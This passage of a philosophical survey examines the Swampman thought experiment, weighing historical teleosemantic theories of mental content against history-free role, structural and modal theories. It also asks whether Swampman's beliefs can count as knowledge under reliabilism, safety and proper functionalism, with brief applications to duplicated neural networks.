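However, the reason members of a kind are alike may not be part of what makes them members. Papineau holds that nothing could belong to the kind that includes swallows and bats unless selection had shaped it to catch insects. But if a swallow that had formed by chance were catching flies over a pond, an ecologist could hardly leave it out of a count of the insect-eating birds there. Papineau also admits that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today.

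In his earlier paper, Papineau compared knowing a mind's history to knowing that a makeshift spinning wheel was originally a bicycle. If you knew only roughly what the wheel could do, knowing its origin would help you understand its quirks, but if you already knew all its powers, you would learn nothing more about them. This is a good reason to study a mind's history, but it does not show that a mind needs a history to have beliefs.

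### Replacing Swampman with real animals

The comparison with water depends on Swampman being imaginary. Papineau says a few real exceptions would not refute his theory, just as chemistry is compatible with some heavy water (whose molecules contain a heavier form of hydrogen). But if there were many real Swamppeople, teleosemantics would be false. Some critics, including Uwe Peters, have therefore tried to base the objection on real organisms with traits too new for selection to have acted on them.

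Peters considers a time before any animal represented anything. A mutation gives one animal a new inner state that occurs when, say, a predator is near and makes her run. She lives longer as a result and has many offspring, which inherit the state. Their state has a selection history, though only one generation long, so a historical theory can allow that it represents predators. But the theory implies that their mother's state represents nothing, because it has no such history, even though she runs from predators just as they do. Every type of representation must have had a first owner like her, so many real animals have been in something like Swampman's position. Peters argues that gradual evolution does not avoid the problem, because even a gradual process must at some point have produced the first representation.

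Historical theories also face a puzzle about how selection could have started. If the mother's state did not represent predators, representing predators cannot have helped her survive. A historical theorist can reply that running away when predators were near helped her survive, and that the state could make her run without yet representing anything.

The mother also differs from Swampman because the rest of her body has ancestors. If she already had a system for escaping danger, the new state might get a function from that system, as a chameleon's new skin pattern gets one from the mechanism that produces it. Richmond thinks that critics can always find objections to real cases like this, and that Swampman is useful because he has no ancestors.

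It is also unclear whether there are enough of these animals to worry Papineau. Each type of representation has one first owner and perhaps millions of later ones, which is more like the case of heavy water. Peters does show that historical theories have some odd consequences for real animals, but they are much less odd than the consequence for Swampman. It is not very surprising that a simple animal's new reflex means nothing at first, whereas it is hard to believe that a man discussing his career has no thoughts.

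### Two laboratories

Richmond agrees with Millikan that Swampman is not a good counterexample. Even if the best explanation of Swampman's behaviour mentioned beliefs, he might not have any, just as traffic engineers can model traffic as a fluid although it isn't one. Richmond uses Swampman to test what explanations in cognitive science depend on.

He models his argument on how a teacher might correct a confused physics student. Explanations in quantum mechanics mention observation, so the student concludes that they require conscious observers. The teacher might ask the student to imagine a universe without conscious beings, in which a physics laboratory pops into existence and runs a standard experiment. The usual explanations would work equally well there, so they do not depend on consciousness. It does not matter that the universe is unrealistic. Neuroscientists reason similarly when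 they remove part of an animal's brain and find that the animal performs some task as well as before. They conclude that intact animals do not use that part for the task, although the animal they tested was not intact.

Richmond removes history in the same way, by imagining that Swampman is sent to one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson to another. The scientists don't know which man they have. They give him questionnaires, time his responses, scan his brain and build models that treat some of his brain states as representations. Richmond can find no way in which the models of Swampman would be worse. They would predict his behaviour equally well, reveal just as much about how his brain produces it, and be equally useful to doctors. So the success of these explanations does not depend on selection history. Many teleosemanticists agree that we should define a scientific kind by its role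 in explanations. Richmond concludes that if they are right, the definition of representation should not mention selection history.

This argument does not depend on premise 2, because it does not rely on Swampman having beliefs. But it does rely on representation being something that scientists use to explain present behaviour. Two laboratories could not tell Davidson's sunburned skin from an exact duplicate either, and they could explain equally well why both were sore. This would not show that skin can be sunburned without exposure to the sun.

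An experiment that removes one factor can mislead if another factor produces the same effect. In a 2016 study of depth perception, Hartle and Wilcox removed the cues that require two eyes, and people could still judge depth, but the test images turned out to contain unintended cues that worked with one eye. Similarly, the scientists studying Swampman might be making up for his missing history in some hidden way, perhaps by relying more on his behaviour than on his brain. Richmond replies that they would have no reason to, since they do not know that their subject is Swampman.

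That rules out a deliberate change of method, but both laboratories would also rely on what scientists have learned from ordinary people. Millikan could say that this knowledge applies to Davidson for a good reason and to Swampman only by luck. Richmond considers a similar complaint, that the explanations work only because philosophers made Swampman so much like Davidson. He replies that experiments work this way too. Scientists who study hunting in toads show them cardboard worms, which have to be enough like real worms to set off the same response. He also notes that scientists can study organisms whose evolutionary past they do not know. A laboratory that had to start from nothing with Swampman would need more time, but there is no obvious fact it would be unable to discover.

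Another objection is that Swampman has a selection history by the time he reaches the laboratory, because he has spent the morning surviving and learning. Richmond replies that the story works just as well if Swampman goes to the laboratory sooner. Richmond also argues that theorists who count learning as selection usually count evolution too, so they have to explain why removing all of Swampman's evolutionary past makes no difference.

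The point about evolution is weak against a theory like Shea's, on which either learning or evolution can be enough. Losing one of them need not make a visible difference, and Richmond himself warns that removing a brain area can have no effect because another area does the same work. Testing Swampman sooner is more effective, but he would still be learning during the tests.

Lalor thinks Swampman would need hardly any time to acquire states with content. Suppose Swampman appears just as Lalor is about to wave away a fly, and both begin to move a hand. Swampman will soon stop if there is no fly near him, but if there is one, he will keep waving and follow it with his eyes. Lalor claims that by then the states controlling Swampman's hand are about the fly. On this view content still requires some contact with the world, but a moment may be enough. That would make it impossible to test Swampman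 before he has any relevant history, and it would mean that content needs far less history than Millikan thought.

### Replies still open to the teleosemanticist

A teleosemanticist could say that the two laboratories are explaining different things. Perhaps cognitive science explains successful behaviour, and nothing Swampman does can count as success because he has no selection history to give him ends. Richmond replies that scientists can describe what needs explaining without this notion of success. For example, given certain cues, a person gets from one place to another more often than they would by chance, and so does Swampman.

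Richmond's description may leave out error. Suppose Davidson walks into a glass door. The scientists studying him will say that he represented the way as clear when it was not. If Swampman walks into one, those studying him will say the same. On a historical theory, their explanation of Swampman's accident then refers to a mistake that he did not make. To turn this into a good reply to Richmond, a teleosemanticist would have to show that only the past, and not Swampman's present needs and goals, can determine what counts as a mistake.

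Papineau's later paper suggests another reply. Selection helps to explain why so many unrelated animals represent the world in similar ways, and neither laboratory asks about this because each studies only one man. Richmond accepts that selection history matters when scientists ask how a brain evolved, but he treats that as a separate question from how the brain supports memory or navigation. He asks teleosemanticists to name a goal that representational explanations have in practice and that the Swampman laboratory would fail to reach. Explaining the similarity among unrelated animals does not seem to be such a goal.

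One can also accept that both laboratories would succeed and still deny that Swampman has real content. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* compares him to a hiker who finds a rock that happens to have the same layout as Davidson's house. The hiker could use the rock to work out where a room was, although the rock does not represent the house. A structure in Swampman's brain matches the house by the same sort of luck, and it guides him well. For practical purposes, we can talk as if it had content.

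On this view, the two men differ when a brain structure fits two things equally well. If one of Davidson's states fits elms and beeches equally well, it is about whichever kind of tree originally shaped it. No tree shaped Swampman's state, so nothing makes it about one rather than the other. This position is consistent, but it gives history a much smaller role. The as-if content explains everything the laboratories can observe, and history is needed only to determine what a state is about when present facts leave that open.

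### When the duplicates are real

The defence based on the comparison with water depends on duplicates being imaginary. Duplicates of neural networks are real and common, but most don't threaten the defence, because they are copies of trained models and so have a training run in their past. It is threatened only by real systems that fill the role of beliefs, or of simpler representations, and have no selection history at all. A network whose random weights happened to work well might be one, but only very small ones are at all likely to occur, and these do nothing much like believing.

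Even so, a very small network might do something like what the frog's cells do, and a programmer could generate thousands of them. Papineau said in 2001 that exceptions would refute his theory if they were frequent enough and there was no good theoretical reason to set them aside. It would be strange if frequency mattered here, because the nature of representation would then depend on how long someone ran a program.

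His 2022 account handles this better, because it depends on whether selection explains why the features of representation occur together. Tiny random networks would have few of those features, so they would do little to undermine the explanation. Enough large networks that had all of the features, with no training or other selection in their past, would undermine it. The water defence is therefore weaker for software than for people, because it depends on what programmers can produce, but copied models alone do not defeat it.

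The real-kinds reply loses more of its force. Millikan objected that Swampman resembles us by coincidence. But an engineer who has tested a network has an excellent reason to expect the same outputs from its duplicate, whatever their histories. Millikan conceded that Davidson and his double are the same in this way.

Richmond's experiment could also actually be carried out with a neural network. Two teams could receive the same file with different accounts of how its weights were produced. Each team could repeat the other's measurements of the network and get the same results. They could still disagree about what the network's states were supposed to do, but a defender of the historical theories would have to show how that mattered to anything either team was trying to explain.

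## Can states have content without the right history?

Some philosophers think that Swampman's states have content from his first moment, before he has any history. They try to explain this content by what a state does now, what its structure matches, or what it would contribute to the creature's life. On views like Daniel Dennett's, a creature has beliefs if treating it as a believer is the best way to predict it, so Swampman can have them too.

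### What a state does now

Suppose that a certain state arises in someone whenever she believes both that it is raining and that it is cold, and that the state can lead her back to either belief. The state seems to mean that it is raining and cold, and learning how she came to be wired this way would add nothing. Role theories extend this idea to thoughts in general:

*State S means p if and only if S has the causes and effects that are distinctive of a thought that p.*

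For the thought that a cat is nearby, the causes would include seeing a cat in good light, and the effects would include turning to look at it and concluding that an animal is nearby. A full list of these causes and effects is hard to give without relying on what the thought is about. But if someone could give one for Davidson, Swampman would meet the same conditions, because he has the same dispositions.

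Millikan describes a version of role theory on which psychology needs only "narrow content", which corresponds to a person's dispositions to respond to inputs with outputs. On this view, reference also depends on relations to the outside world. Putnam's speaker on Earth and his double would then share the narrow content of their "water" thoughts, although one refers to H2O and the other to XYZ. So narrow content alone doesn't determine what would make a thought true. To explain truth and error, a role theory has to include things outside the head among a state's causes and effects.

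Such a theory also needs to avoid the disjunction problem, or Swampman will have made no mistake when crumpled paper triggers his cat state. A role theorist can reply that if he walked closer and saw the paper clearly, he would drop the thought and stop looking for a cat. On this view, his first response is a mistake because he is disposed to correct it, and that disposition is a fact about him now. But this answer covers only errors that a creature would correct if it looked again, and a frog that keeps snapping at pellets is not disposed to correct its error.

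*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. Its examples show why information alone can't account for misrepresentation. Prism glasses can flip the image that enters someone's eyes, so that she reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her brain states still carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so we can't tell from the information alone that they misrepresent it. If we also consider how she uses those states, we can trace the mistaken reach to a state that had the effects appropriate to an object on the left.

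Even so, we can call the reach bad only if we assume that she was trying to grasp the object. Baker and colleagues also warn that finding a state's causal role may not reveal a single content, and they give the continuing dispute about the frog as an example.

### Inner maps

A map can guide you through a town because the relations between its marks match the relations between the streets. Some theories explain mental representation in a similar way. In a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite each other strongly, so the connections between cells match the layout of the places. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes models in which the rat's brain runs this network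 offline and uses the match to find the shortest route to a goal.

A match is not enough for representation, because matches are too easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Williams therefore adds two requirements, drawing on Shea. The system's processing has to respond to the inner relations. If a person's neurons differed slightly in colour, the differences might match something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The system's success also has to depend on the match with the particular thing represented. A frog can be very good at catching flies whatever the asteroids are doing. In outline:

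*Structure R represents structure W if relations within R match relations within W, the system's processing responds to the relations within R, and the match helps to explain the system's success at its tasks.*

Swampman seems to meet this condition when he walks to Davidson's kitchen. Something in his brain matches the layout of the house, and he gets there because of that match. If this brain state had a doorway in the wrong place and he walked into the wall, we could say it misrepresented the house.

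This explanation of the error works only if getting to the kitchen was his task, because otherwise the collision was just something his body did and not a failure. According to Williams, a system gets its tasks from the processes that stabilised its behaviour in the past, which for a language model means its training. A structural theory of that kind still depends on history, so it implies that Swampman would have an inner map but no task to use it for. A structural theorist who wants to say that Swampman has content immediately has to base his tasks on his present needs or goals.

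### What would help the creature

In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) keeps the teleosemantic idea that functions explain content but defines functions without reference to the past. On this account, a part has the function of doing F if doing F would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness (roughly, its success in passing on its genes, including through relatives). A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping would help. Swampman's heart has the same function from the start.

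Almost anything might help in some imaginable situation. If wiggling your ears killed approaching predators, it would be very useful, but killing predators is not a function of your ears. Nanay therefore considers only situations fairly close to the actual one. A part has the function of doing F if there is a fairly close situation in which it does F and doing F adds to fitness, and that situation is closer to the actual one than any in which it does F and doing F adds nothing to fitness. Nanay leaves the actual situation out of the comparison because otherwise any helpful thing a part happened to do would be its function.

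The main argument for this theory concerns how we classify things like hearts, and it doesn't rely on Swampman. On historical theories, your heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, so these theories need a way to define hearts. Biologists often define them by their function of pumping blood, but a theory of function can't use that definition without being circular. Nanay avoids the circularity by looking only at the individual part and what it would do. Historical theorists may also be able to avoid it, since Millikan groups hearts by copying rather than by function. The argument therefore depends on whether copying can pick out the right groups.

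Applied to mental states, the theory gives this condition:

*State S represents X if and only if S's carrying information about X would contribute to the organism's fitness.*

Nanay applies the theory only to states that directly guide action. To pick up a cup, you need to represent its position, size and weight, or you would reach the wrong way or use the wrong grip. Such a state is incorrect if it attributes the wrong position, size or weight to the cup. The theory allows Swampman to represent a cup's position as soon as he exists. It does not cover beliefs, so it leaves open whether he believes anything about his career.

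One objection is that accurate representations can be harmful. Suppose someone throws a hand grenade at you, and you represent its position and size so accurately that you catch it. Nanay replies that the same information would help you in nearby situations where you used it to duck. The state represented the grenade correctly, but your other beliefs and desires led you to use the information badly.

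Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that a creature can lose content too easily on this theory. If keepers in a breeding programme protected an animal so completely that nothing it did affected its fitness, carrying information about its food bowl would no longer contribute to its fitness. Its states would then represent nothing, even though it would still walk to the bowl and eat. Severe injury or illness could have the same effect.

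Hundertmark finds a similar problem in Timothy Schroeder's theory, which derives functions from regulation, as when a thermostat corrects a room's temperature after it departs from a target. On this theory, a perceptual state represents prey if the system that produces the state would correct any mismatch between it and the presence of prey. This gives a clear account of error, since a misrepresentation is a mismatch that the system is organised to remove. But the visual system can't correct anything in complete darkness, and people can still have visual hallucinations there.

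The natural response is to look at how the system would behave in standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in plastic film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble, because the standard conditions for testing solubility don't include plastic film. Hundertmark argues that this response still relies on history. The standard conditions for an eye include a healthy optic nerve, working muscles and enough light, and the best explanation of why these belong together is that the visual system was designed, or selected, to work in them.

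This problem is serious but may not be fatal. Chemists specify standard conditions for sugar's solubility without asking where the sugar came from. A history-free theorist might try to specify standard conditions for eyes in the same way, perhaps as those in which the whole body can keep itself alive. As Hundertmark says, the theorist still has to provide such an account, and it would have to explain why bright light is standard for a human eye but darkness isn't, even if a person could survive for years in the dark.

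### Goals and kinds of parts

In *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini define functions as stable contributions to the objective goals of organisms in a biological population. The main goals are survival and inclusive fitness. Piccinini's later *Situated Neural Representations* (2022) lists survival, development, reproduction and helping others. These are goals only in the sense that achieving them takes work and that a population dies out if none of its members achieve them.

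This account explains malfunction by comparing a part with others of its type. A failing heart has the function of pumping because other hearts contribute to survival by pumping. The account also has to distinguish real failure from a harmless pause. In *Teleological Functions*, Piccinini discusses Elselijn Kingma's example of a stomach that contains food but isn't digesting it. Nothing is wrong if the body has diverted blood to the muscles during hard running, but the stomach is malfunctioning if poison has paralysed it, even though its contribution to survival at that moment is the same. Piccinini argues that a part malfunctions if it fails to do something the organism needs and the failure isn't due to a more urgent use of the same resources, a distinction that doesn't require a selection history.

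Whether Swampman's parts have functions on this account depends on how it sorts parts into types. If his heart is grouped with human hearts because it has the same structure, it has their function as soon as he appears. If the grouping requires descent, his heart lacks that function, and it is also unclear which population he belongs to.

Piccinini identifies the content of a brain state with its power to track something in the world and guide behaviour towards it. Swampman's brain states have that power immediately. But Piccinini also holds that learning creates content, through constant feedback between brain, body and surroundings, and Swampman has not learned anything yet. A theory of content may therefore still require history, even if its definition of function does not include selection.

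Marshall Abrams's theory depends more on history. In *Probabilistic Foundations of Teleology and Content* (2002), he argues that content should depend on functions that come from the past but not from selection. These functions depend on comparisons between past probabilities and between the fitness of certain ancestors. Swampman has no ancestors, so the theory gives no grounds for saying his states have content.

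### A sum written in dust

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski holds that the meaning of something is what it has been optimised to reflect. In the essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if a process such as natural selection, training or a person's effort shaped it towards some goal. It is structurally optimised if we can predict many of its features by supposing that it serves some goal well, whatever its origin. For example, we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by supposing that they are good ways to win. Similarly, we can predict a great deal about Swampman by supposing that his organs are good at keeping him alive and his thoughts are good at matching the world.

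If meaning requires only structural optimisation, Swampman's thoughts have meaning from the start. To test this idea, Demski imagines particles drifting through space that briefly happen to spell out "1+1=2". The universe contains so much gas and dust, in so many changing arrangements, that something like this may well happen somewhere.

Demski thinks the particles may count as structurally optimised, even though the best way to predict gas in general is to suppose that it moves at random. In an invented example, a patch of space is divided into 100 cells, each with an even chance of containing a particle. The chance of any exact pattern is 1 in 2 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 1.3 million trillion trillion. Among 10 million trillion trillion such patches, we would expect about eight to spell out the sum in one particular way. The random hypothesis predicts gas in general very well, and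 even predicts that these eight or so patches will exist. For one of those patches alone, though, we could instead suppose that the particles are arranged to state a true sum. If that hypothesis gives the pattern a chance of 1 in 1,000, it predicts the pattern more than a thousand trillion trillion times better than the random hypothesis does.

Demski argues that we have to be able to judge things individually, as we do with Swampman, who, like the dust, is an enormous coincidence. A purely structural view then seems to imply that the dust means that one plus one is two. A historical view avoids this result, but on that view Swampman's thoughts mean nothing at first, although Demski suggests that his brain would soon begin to optimise them. Demski treats this as a choice between two usable notions rather than a question with one right answer.

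James Diacoumis, whose objection to an earlier post prompted the essay, thinks we can accept that Swampman has thoughts without accepting that the dust pattern has content. On his view, states normally acquire content through optimisation, but they have it because of their present causal role. Swampman's brain, like Davidson's, is full of parts that produce states and parts that use them. But nothing produced the dust pattern in order to pass it on, and nothing uses it. If an astronaut read it, the meaning would come from the astronaut's own understanding of arithmetic.

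This is a good reply, because it separates Swampman from the dust by a difference that exists now. It also makes predicting a pattern well insufficient for content, so Diacoumis has given up the purely structural view that Demski described. He now has to explain what makes something a producer or a consumer. Millikan can define a consumer as a mechanism selected for using certain signals, but Diacoumis has to define it by what it does. If any physical process that responds to another counts as a consumer, the theory gives content to far too many things. For instance, rain raises the level of a pond, and the rising water pushes a floating branch over a dam, but the water level doesn't represent to the branch that it has rained.

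The dust also shows why mistakes are a problem for a structural view. Suppose the particles had spelled "1+1=3". We could suppose they were arranged to state a true sum and something went wrong, or that they were arranged to state a false one. The second supposition predicts the pattern at least as well, so nothing about this single pattern makes it an error. Swampman's errors are easier to identify because he has thousands of connected states. If nearly all of them fit the house and one puts a doorway in the wrong place, the simplest description of the whole set is that it matches the house well but has a flaw.

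### Which content?

A theory can give Swampman content without determining which content he has. In Demski's example, someone says "wire" when he means a hose. His own efforts are aimed at making the word correspond to hoses, while other speakers, who will correct him, keep it tied to wires. Demski accepts both descriptions, so the man means a hose although the word does not. This works because we can identify two processes. If we have only a present structure that several goals would predict equally well, we can't identify a process, so we have no reason to prefer one content to another. Diacoumis acknowledges a similar problem, since several consumers might explain the same state.

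On a theory based on the frog's present needs, firing at a pellet can be an error because pellets would not feed it. The theory doesn't need to refer to earlier frogs. But "fly", "food" and "source of nutrients" all fit those needs equally well as descriptions of what the frog's state represents, at least where the only food that flies past is flies. Baker and colleagues describe the same difficulty in research practice, where what a state represents can depend on whether the scientist describes an animal's task as getting through a maze or as finding food.

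Nanay claims to avoid this problem by considering only the properties that an action requires. The producer and the consumer of a state that represents these properties both serve the same action, so the theorist doesn't have to choose between them. This works well for the position of a cup. For the frog, it seems to work only by leaving out what is at that position. If the firing represents just the direction and distance of a target, a frog that hits a pellet has represented it correctly. If the firing also represents the target as prey, the theorist again has to choose between flies, food and nutrients.

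Historical theories have the same problem, as the dispute between Papineau and Neander about the frog showed, but their defenders have more facts to draw on. If a state fits elms and beeches equally well, as in the earlier case, a history-free theorist has to accept that it is about both, or about neither in particular. That is a real drawback, but a smaller one than having to conclude that Swampman has no thoughts. He could still believe that there was a tree in front of him and be wrong if it was a lamp post.

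Nanay also allows functions to vary with what we are trying to explain, because our explanatory interests help determine which situations count as close. That could settle some of these cases, but Hundertmark points out that it is hard to reconcile with the theory's purpose. If functions depend on our interests, and interests are thoughts with content, the theory uses content to explain content. Artiga raises a more basic objection in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, that the property Nanay describes is not what scientists normally mean when they say something has a function.

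### Duplicates in the same place and in different places

Suppose Davidson had survived, and he and Swampman stood in turn at the same kitchen door. They would have the same dispositions, inner map and needs, and the same information would help them both. On any theory that uses only these facts, their states have the same content, and if one of them misrepresents where a cup is, so does the other. The exceptions are theories that still depend on history, for example by defining a system's tasks by what it learned to do or by classifying hearts by descent.

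Duplicates who live in different places can have beliefs about different people. In a paper reprinted in his *Collected Papers, Volume 1* (2011), Stephen Stich imagines a double in a distant part of the universe who also says "Eisenhower played golf". Stich's belief is about the American president, whose hand he almost shook during the 1956 election campaign. The double's belief is about some other statesman, so one belief could be true and the other false.

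Like Putnam's speakers, Stich and his double differ in both their pasts and their surroundings, so we need a new duplicate to separate the effects of each. Suppose lightning makes a copy of Stich on Earth today. The copy can't meet Eisenhower, who is dead. But if someone challenged the copy's claim about golf, he would look it up in local books, which are about Eisenhower. A role theorist could use this disposition and the books actually there to explain why the copy is talking about Eisenhower. If the copy had appeared on the double's planet instead, the same disposition would have led him to books about the other man.

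The same can happen with neural networks. Suppose two factories run copies of a small network that reads the voltage from a level sensor, and a number inside the network goes high when the voltage falls. One factory's sensor is in an oil tank, and the other's is in a water tank. Under a theory that counts outside causes and effects, the number can mean "oil low" in one network and "water low" in the other, even if both receive exactly the same voltages. An auditor would have to follow the cable to the tank to find out which, but would not need to know where the weights came from.

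## If the duplicate has beliefs, can they be knowledge?

Suppose one of the history-free accounts of content is right, and Swampman has ordinary beliefs from his first moment. He believes that he taught a seminar last Tuesday and that Paris is in France. Philosophers disagree about what turns a true belief into knowledge, and their theories have different implications for Swampman.

All of them agree that Swampman's apparent memory of last Tuesday's seminar gives him a false belief, because he did not exist then. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, points out that the same is true of every belief of Swampman's that corresponds to one of Davidson's memories of his own life. The belief about Paris is a better test, because it is true whoever holds it. Davidson learned it from a teacher or an atlas, whereas Swampman has had it since he came into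 existence.

### Reliable now, or reliable all along

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead to the truth. He concluded that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the processes that caused it, a view known as reliabilism. He also held that a belief must be justified to be knowledge.

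Reasoning and memory need special treatment. Good reasoning from false premises can lead to false conclusions, and memory cannot turn an old mistake into a truth. Goldman therefore required these processes to be only conditionally reliable, which means that most of the beliefs they produce are true if the beliefs they start from are true. In outline, his theory has two clauses:

*A belief is justified if it results directly from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, such as perception.*

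*A belief is also justified if it results directly from a conditionally reliable process that starts from other beliefs, such as memory or reasoning, and those beliefs are themselves justified.*

Nothing else makes a belief justified, so every step in a justified belief's history must be sound. Goldman called this a historical theory, in contrast to "current time-slice" theories, on which only facts about the believer at the time matter. His theory explains why someone can still be justified in believing something after forgetting the evidence for it. The evidence was good when they formed the belief, and their memory has preserved the belief since.

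On this theory, Swampman does not know at his first moment that Paris is in France. Goldman counts only processes inside the believer's own nervous system, and none of these produced the belief. In a similar example of Goldman's, a brain surgeon puts a patient into a certain brain state, and the patient suddenly believes, correctly, that he is in that state. Goldman thinks this belief is plainly unjustified.

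Swampman's beliefs do not become justified just because time passes. If he recalls the next day that Paris is in France, his memory has started from an unjustified belief, so the recalled belief is unjustified too. He would have to learn the fact, which he could do in a minute with an atlas.

Swampman's new perceptual beliefs have a much stronger claim to be knowledge. Suppose he sees a cup one second after he appears. Light reaches his eyes, and his brain forms the belief that there is a cup by a process that usually produces true beliefs of this kind. Although Goldman's theory requires each belief to have a history, the believer doesn't need one, and the theory's first clause includes no condition on where the eyes came from.

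A reliabilist who wanted to leave history out altogether could propose this condition instead:

*A true belief is knowledge if the believer's present dispositions sustain it, and most of the beliefs that those dispositions sustain are true in the believer's present surroundings.*

If we consider only his memory for general facts, Swampman seems to know from the start that Paris is in France, since he would do as well as Davidson in a geography quiz. But his memory for events in his own life is very unreliable, and if we treat the two kinds of memory as a single faculty, it might not be reliable enough for knowledge. Goldman acknowledged a similar difficulty with his own theory, in which the same process can count as reliable or unreliable depending on how broadly we describe it.

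Goldman discussed a similar theory. Someone might reason carefully from beliefs that include some unjustified ones. Goldman accepted that her conclusion is justified in a sense, because she did as well as anyone could expect given where she started. But he thought this sense is less relevant to knowledge, which requires the belief's whole history to be sound.

Information about the past can matter to justification even on a history-free theory. Goldman imagines that Jones's parents tell him he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his memories of that time are false. They are lying, but Jones has every reason to trust them. He goes on believing his memories anyway, and Goldman thinks he is not justified, because he would have stopped if he had used his evidence properly. Similarly, if Swampman found out that lightning had arranged his brain, he would have a strong reason to doubt everything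 he seemed to know about geography. He could regain his justification if he also found out that he exactly matched a well-educated man.

### Whether the belief could easily have been false

Imagine a driver who looks at the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. Her eyesight is good and her belief that she sees a barn is true, but she could easily have looked at a fake and believed the same thing. To rule out such cases, Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard proposed that knowledge must be safe. In the form that Graham gives:

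*A belief is safe if, in the circumstances, the believer would not easily form a false belief by the method that produced this one.*

The safety condition has to mention the method used to form the belief. Paris could not easily have been outside France, so if we asked only whether the belief that Paris is in France could easily have been false, even a wild guess would count as safe.

Whether Swampman's belief is safe depends on what we count as his method. If the method is recalling a stored fact, his belief is safe, because he would give the same correct answer every time. If the method includes how the fact came to be stored, his belief is not safe, because he might have believed that Paris is in Spain had the molecules come together slightly differently.

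A more ordinary case suggests that we should consider a belief's origin when we judge whether it is knowledge. A student who has no idea where Paris is tosses a coin to choose between France and Belgium, gets France, and memorises the answer. A week later she has forgotten the coin toss and gives the answer as confidently and consistently as anyone else. Most people would say she still does not know where Paris is, because the coin could easily have landed the other way.

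Unlike the student, who has one lucky belief, Swampman has many thousands of true beliefs that fit together. But they all come from the same accident, so having more of them doesn't make any one of them less lucky. Graham adds that even a perfectly coherent set of beliefs can lack what knowledge requires.

### Plantinga's design plan and Sosa's objection

Alvin Plantinga uses "warrant" for whatever makes the difference between knowledge and merely true belief. He argued that reliability is not enough for it. In an example described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*, Sam has a brain lesion that gives him mostly false beliefs. But one of the processes that the lesion sets up always produces the belief that he has a brain lesion. This process is perfectly reliable, yet Sam does not know that he has a lesion. Plantinga's explanation is that Sam's mind is not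 working as it is supposed to. On his theory, called proper functionalism, a belief has warrant if and only if it meets these conditions:

1. A properly functioning faculty produces the belief.
2. The faculty is in the kind of surroundings that its design suits.
3. The faculty's function is to produce true beliefs.
4. When the faculty functions properly in such surroundings, the beliefs it produces are very likely to be true.

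Plantinga later found a counterexample to his own theory. He imagines parking his Chevrolet van in the football coach's space. The coach's staff tow it away and destroy it, but meanwhile he has won another Chevrolet van without knowing it. His belief that he owns a Chevrolet van is still true, but only by luck. Plantinga therefore added a fifth condition, that the immediate circumstances must be favourable. Graham takes this to mean that the belief must be safe.

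Plantinga says a faculty's "design plan" determines how it should respond in various circumstances. His theory allows the plan to come from God or from evolution, though he favours God. Neither designed Swampman, so Swampman seems to fail the first condition. This verdict is much harsher than Goldman's, because it applies to Swampman's beliefs about the cup as well as those about Paris, and it would still apply after he had spent years at a university.

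In 1993 Sosa used Swampman as an objection to the theory. He thought it possible for Swampman to have warranted beliefs "not long after creation if not right ...". The objection is stronger if it concerns what Swampman learns after he appears. Laurence BonJour illustrates this with a man called Frank, whose mind also came about by chance but works just like ours. Frank has an ordinary education, gets a demanding job and appears to make important contributions to human knowledge. It is hard to believe that he never knows anything himself.

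Plantinga (1993), in *Why We Need Proper Function*, first doubts whether a creature with beliefs could appear by chance. He argues that failing to see that something is impossible is different from seeing that it is possible. He can't see why there couldn't be gold with an atomic weight of 14, but that is little reason to think such gold is possible. The warning is fair, but it gives no reason to think that Swampman is impossible.

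Plantinga's other reply is that if a creature with beliefs could appear by chance, it could presumably appear with a design plan too. Swampman could get drunk or have a heart attack, and we would naturally say that something in him was not working properly. Sosa had already objected that he could not understand what a design plan would be if nothing, conscious or unconscious, had done any designing. Also, if an accidental arrangement of matter can have a design plan, Plantinga has to explain why Sam's lesion, also an accident, does not have its own.

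The encyclopedia describes a third reply, from Plantinga and Kenneth Boyce. They suggest that Swampman's beliefs are true by luck, as in the van case, because it is only an accident that he forms beliefs reliably. This is convincing for the belief about Paris but less so for Frank, who has spent years checking his beliefs against books and other people.

On Sosa's alternative theory, a belief is justified if it comes from an intellectual virtue, roughly a faculty that produces a high proportion of true beliefs. Sam's lesion is not a faculty, so his belief is not justified. Plantinga answers that a faculty is the sort of thing that can function properly or improperly, so Sosa has assumed the idea of proper function he was trying to avoid. He also points out that reliable faculties sometimes go wrong, as when a drunk person with good eyesight sees pink rats.

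To deal with cases like the rats, Sosa added that the believer must track the truth, meaning she would probably believe the claim if it were true and not if it were false. Swampman would not have believed there was a cup if there had been none. But he would have started out believing that Paris was in France even if it were not, because nothing had ever connected his belief to Paris. Davidson's belief would have been different, because his atlas would have been different. By Sosa's own standard, then, Swampman can know about the cup almost immediately, but it is doubtful that he knows at first where Paris is.

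### Graham: a short history may be enough

Graham, in *Warrant, functions, history*, accepts that knowledge depends on functions and that functions depend on history, but denies that this history has to include evolution or a designer. He uses "warrant" more loosely than Plantinga, for a property that even a false belief can have and that he has also called entitlement. In outline:

*A belief is warranted if it results from a normally functioning process that has the function of reliably producing true beliefs.*

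A process functions normally when it works in the way that gave it its function. Graham's later paper distinguishes five grades of warrant, and the lowest requires only the condition above. The fourth also requires that the process be in normal conditions, that the belief be true because the process has functioned normally, and that the process be safe. Graham does not say which grade knowledge requires.

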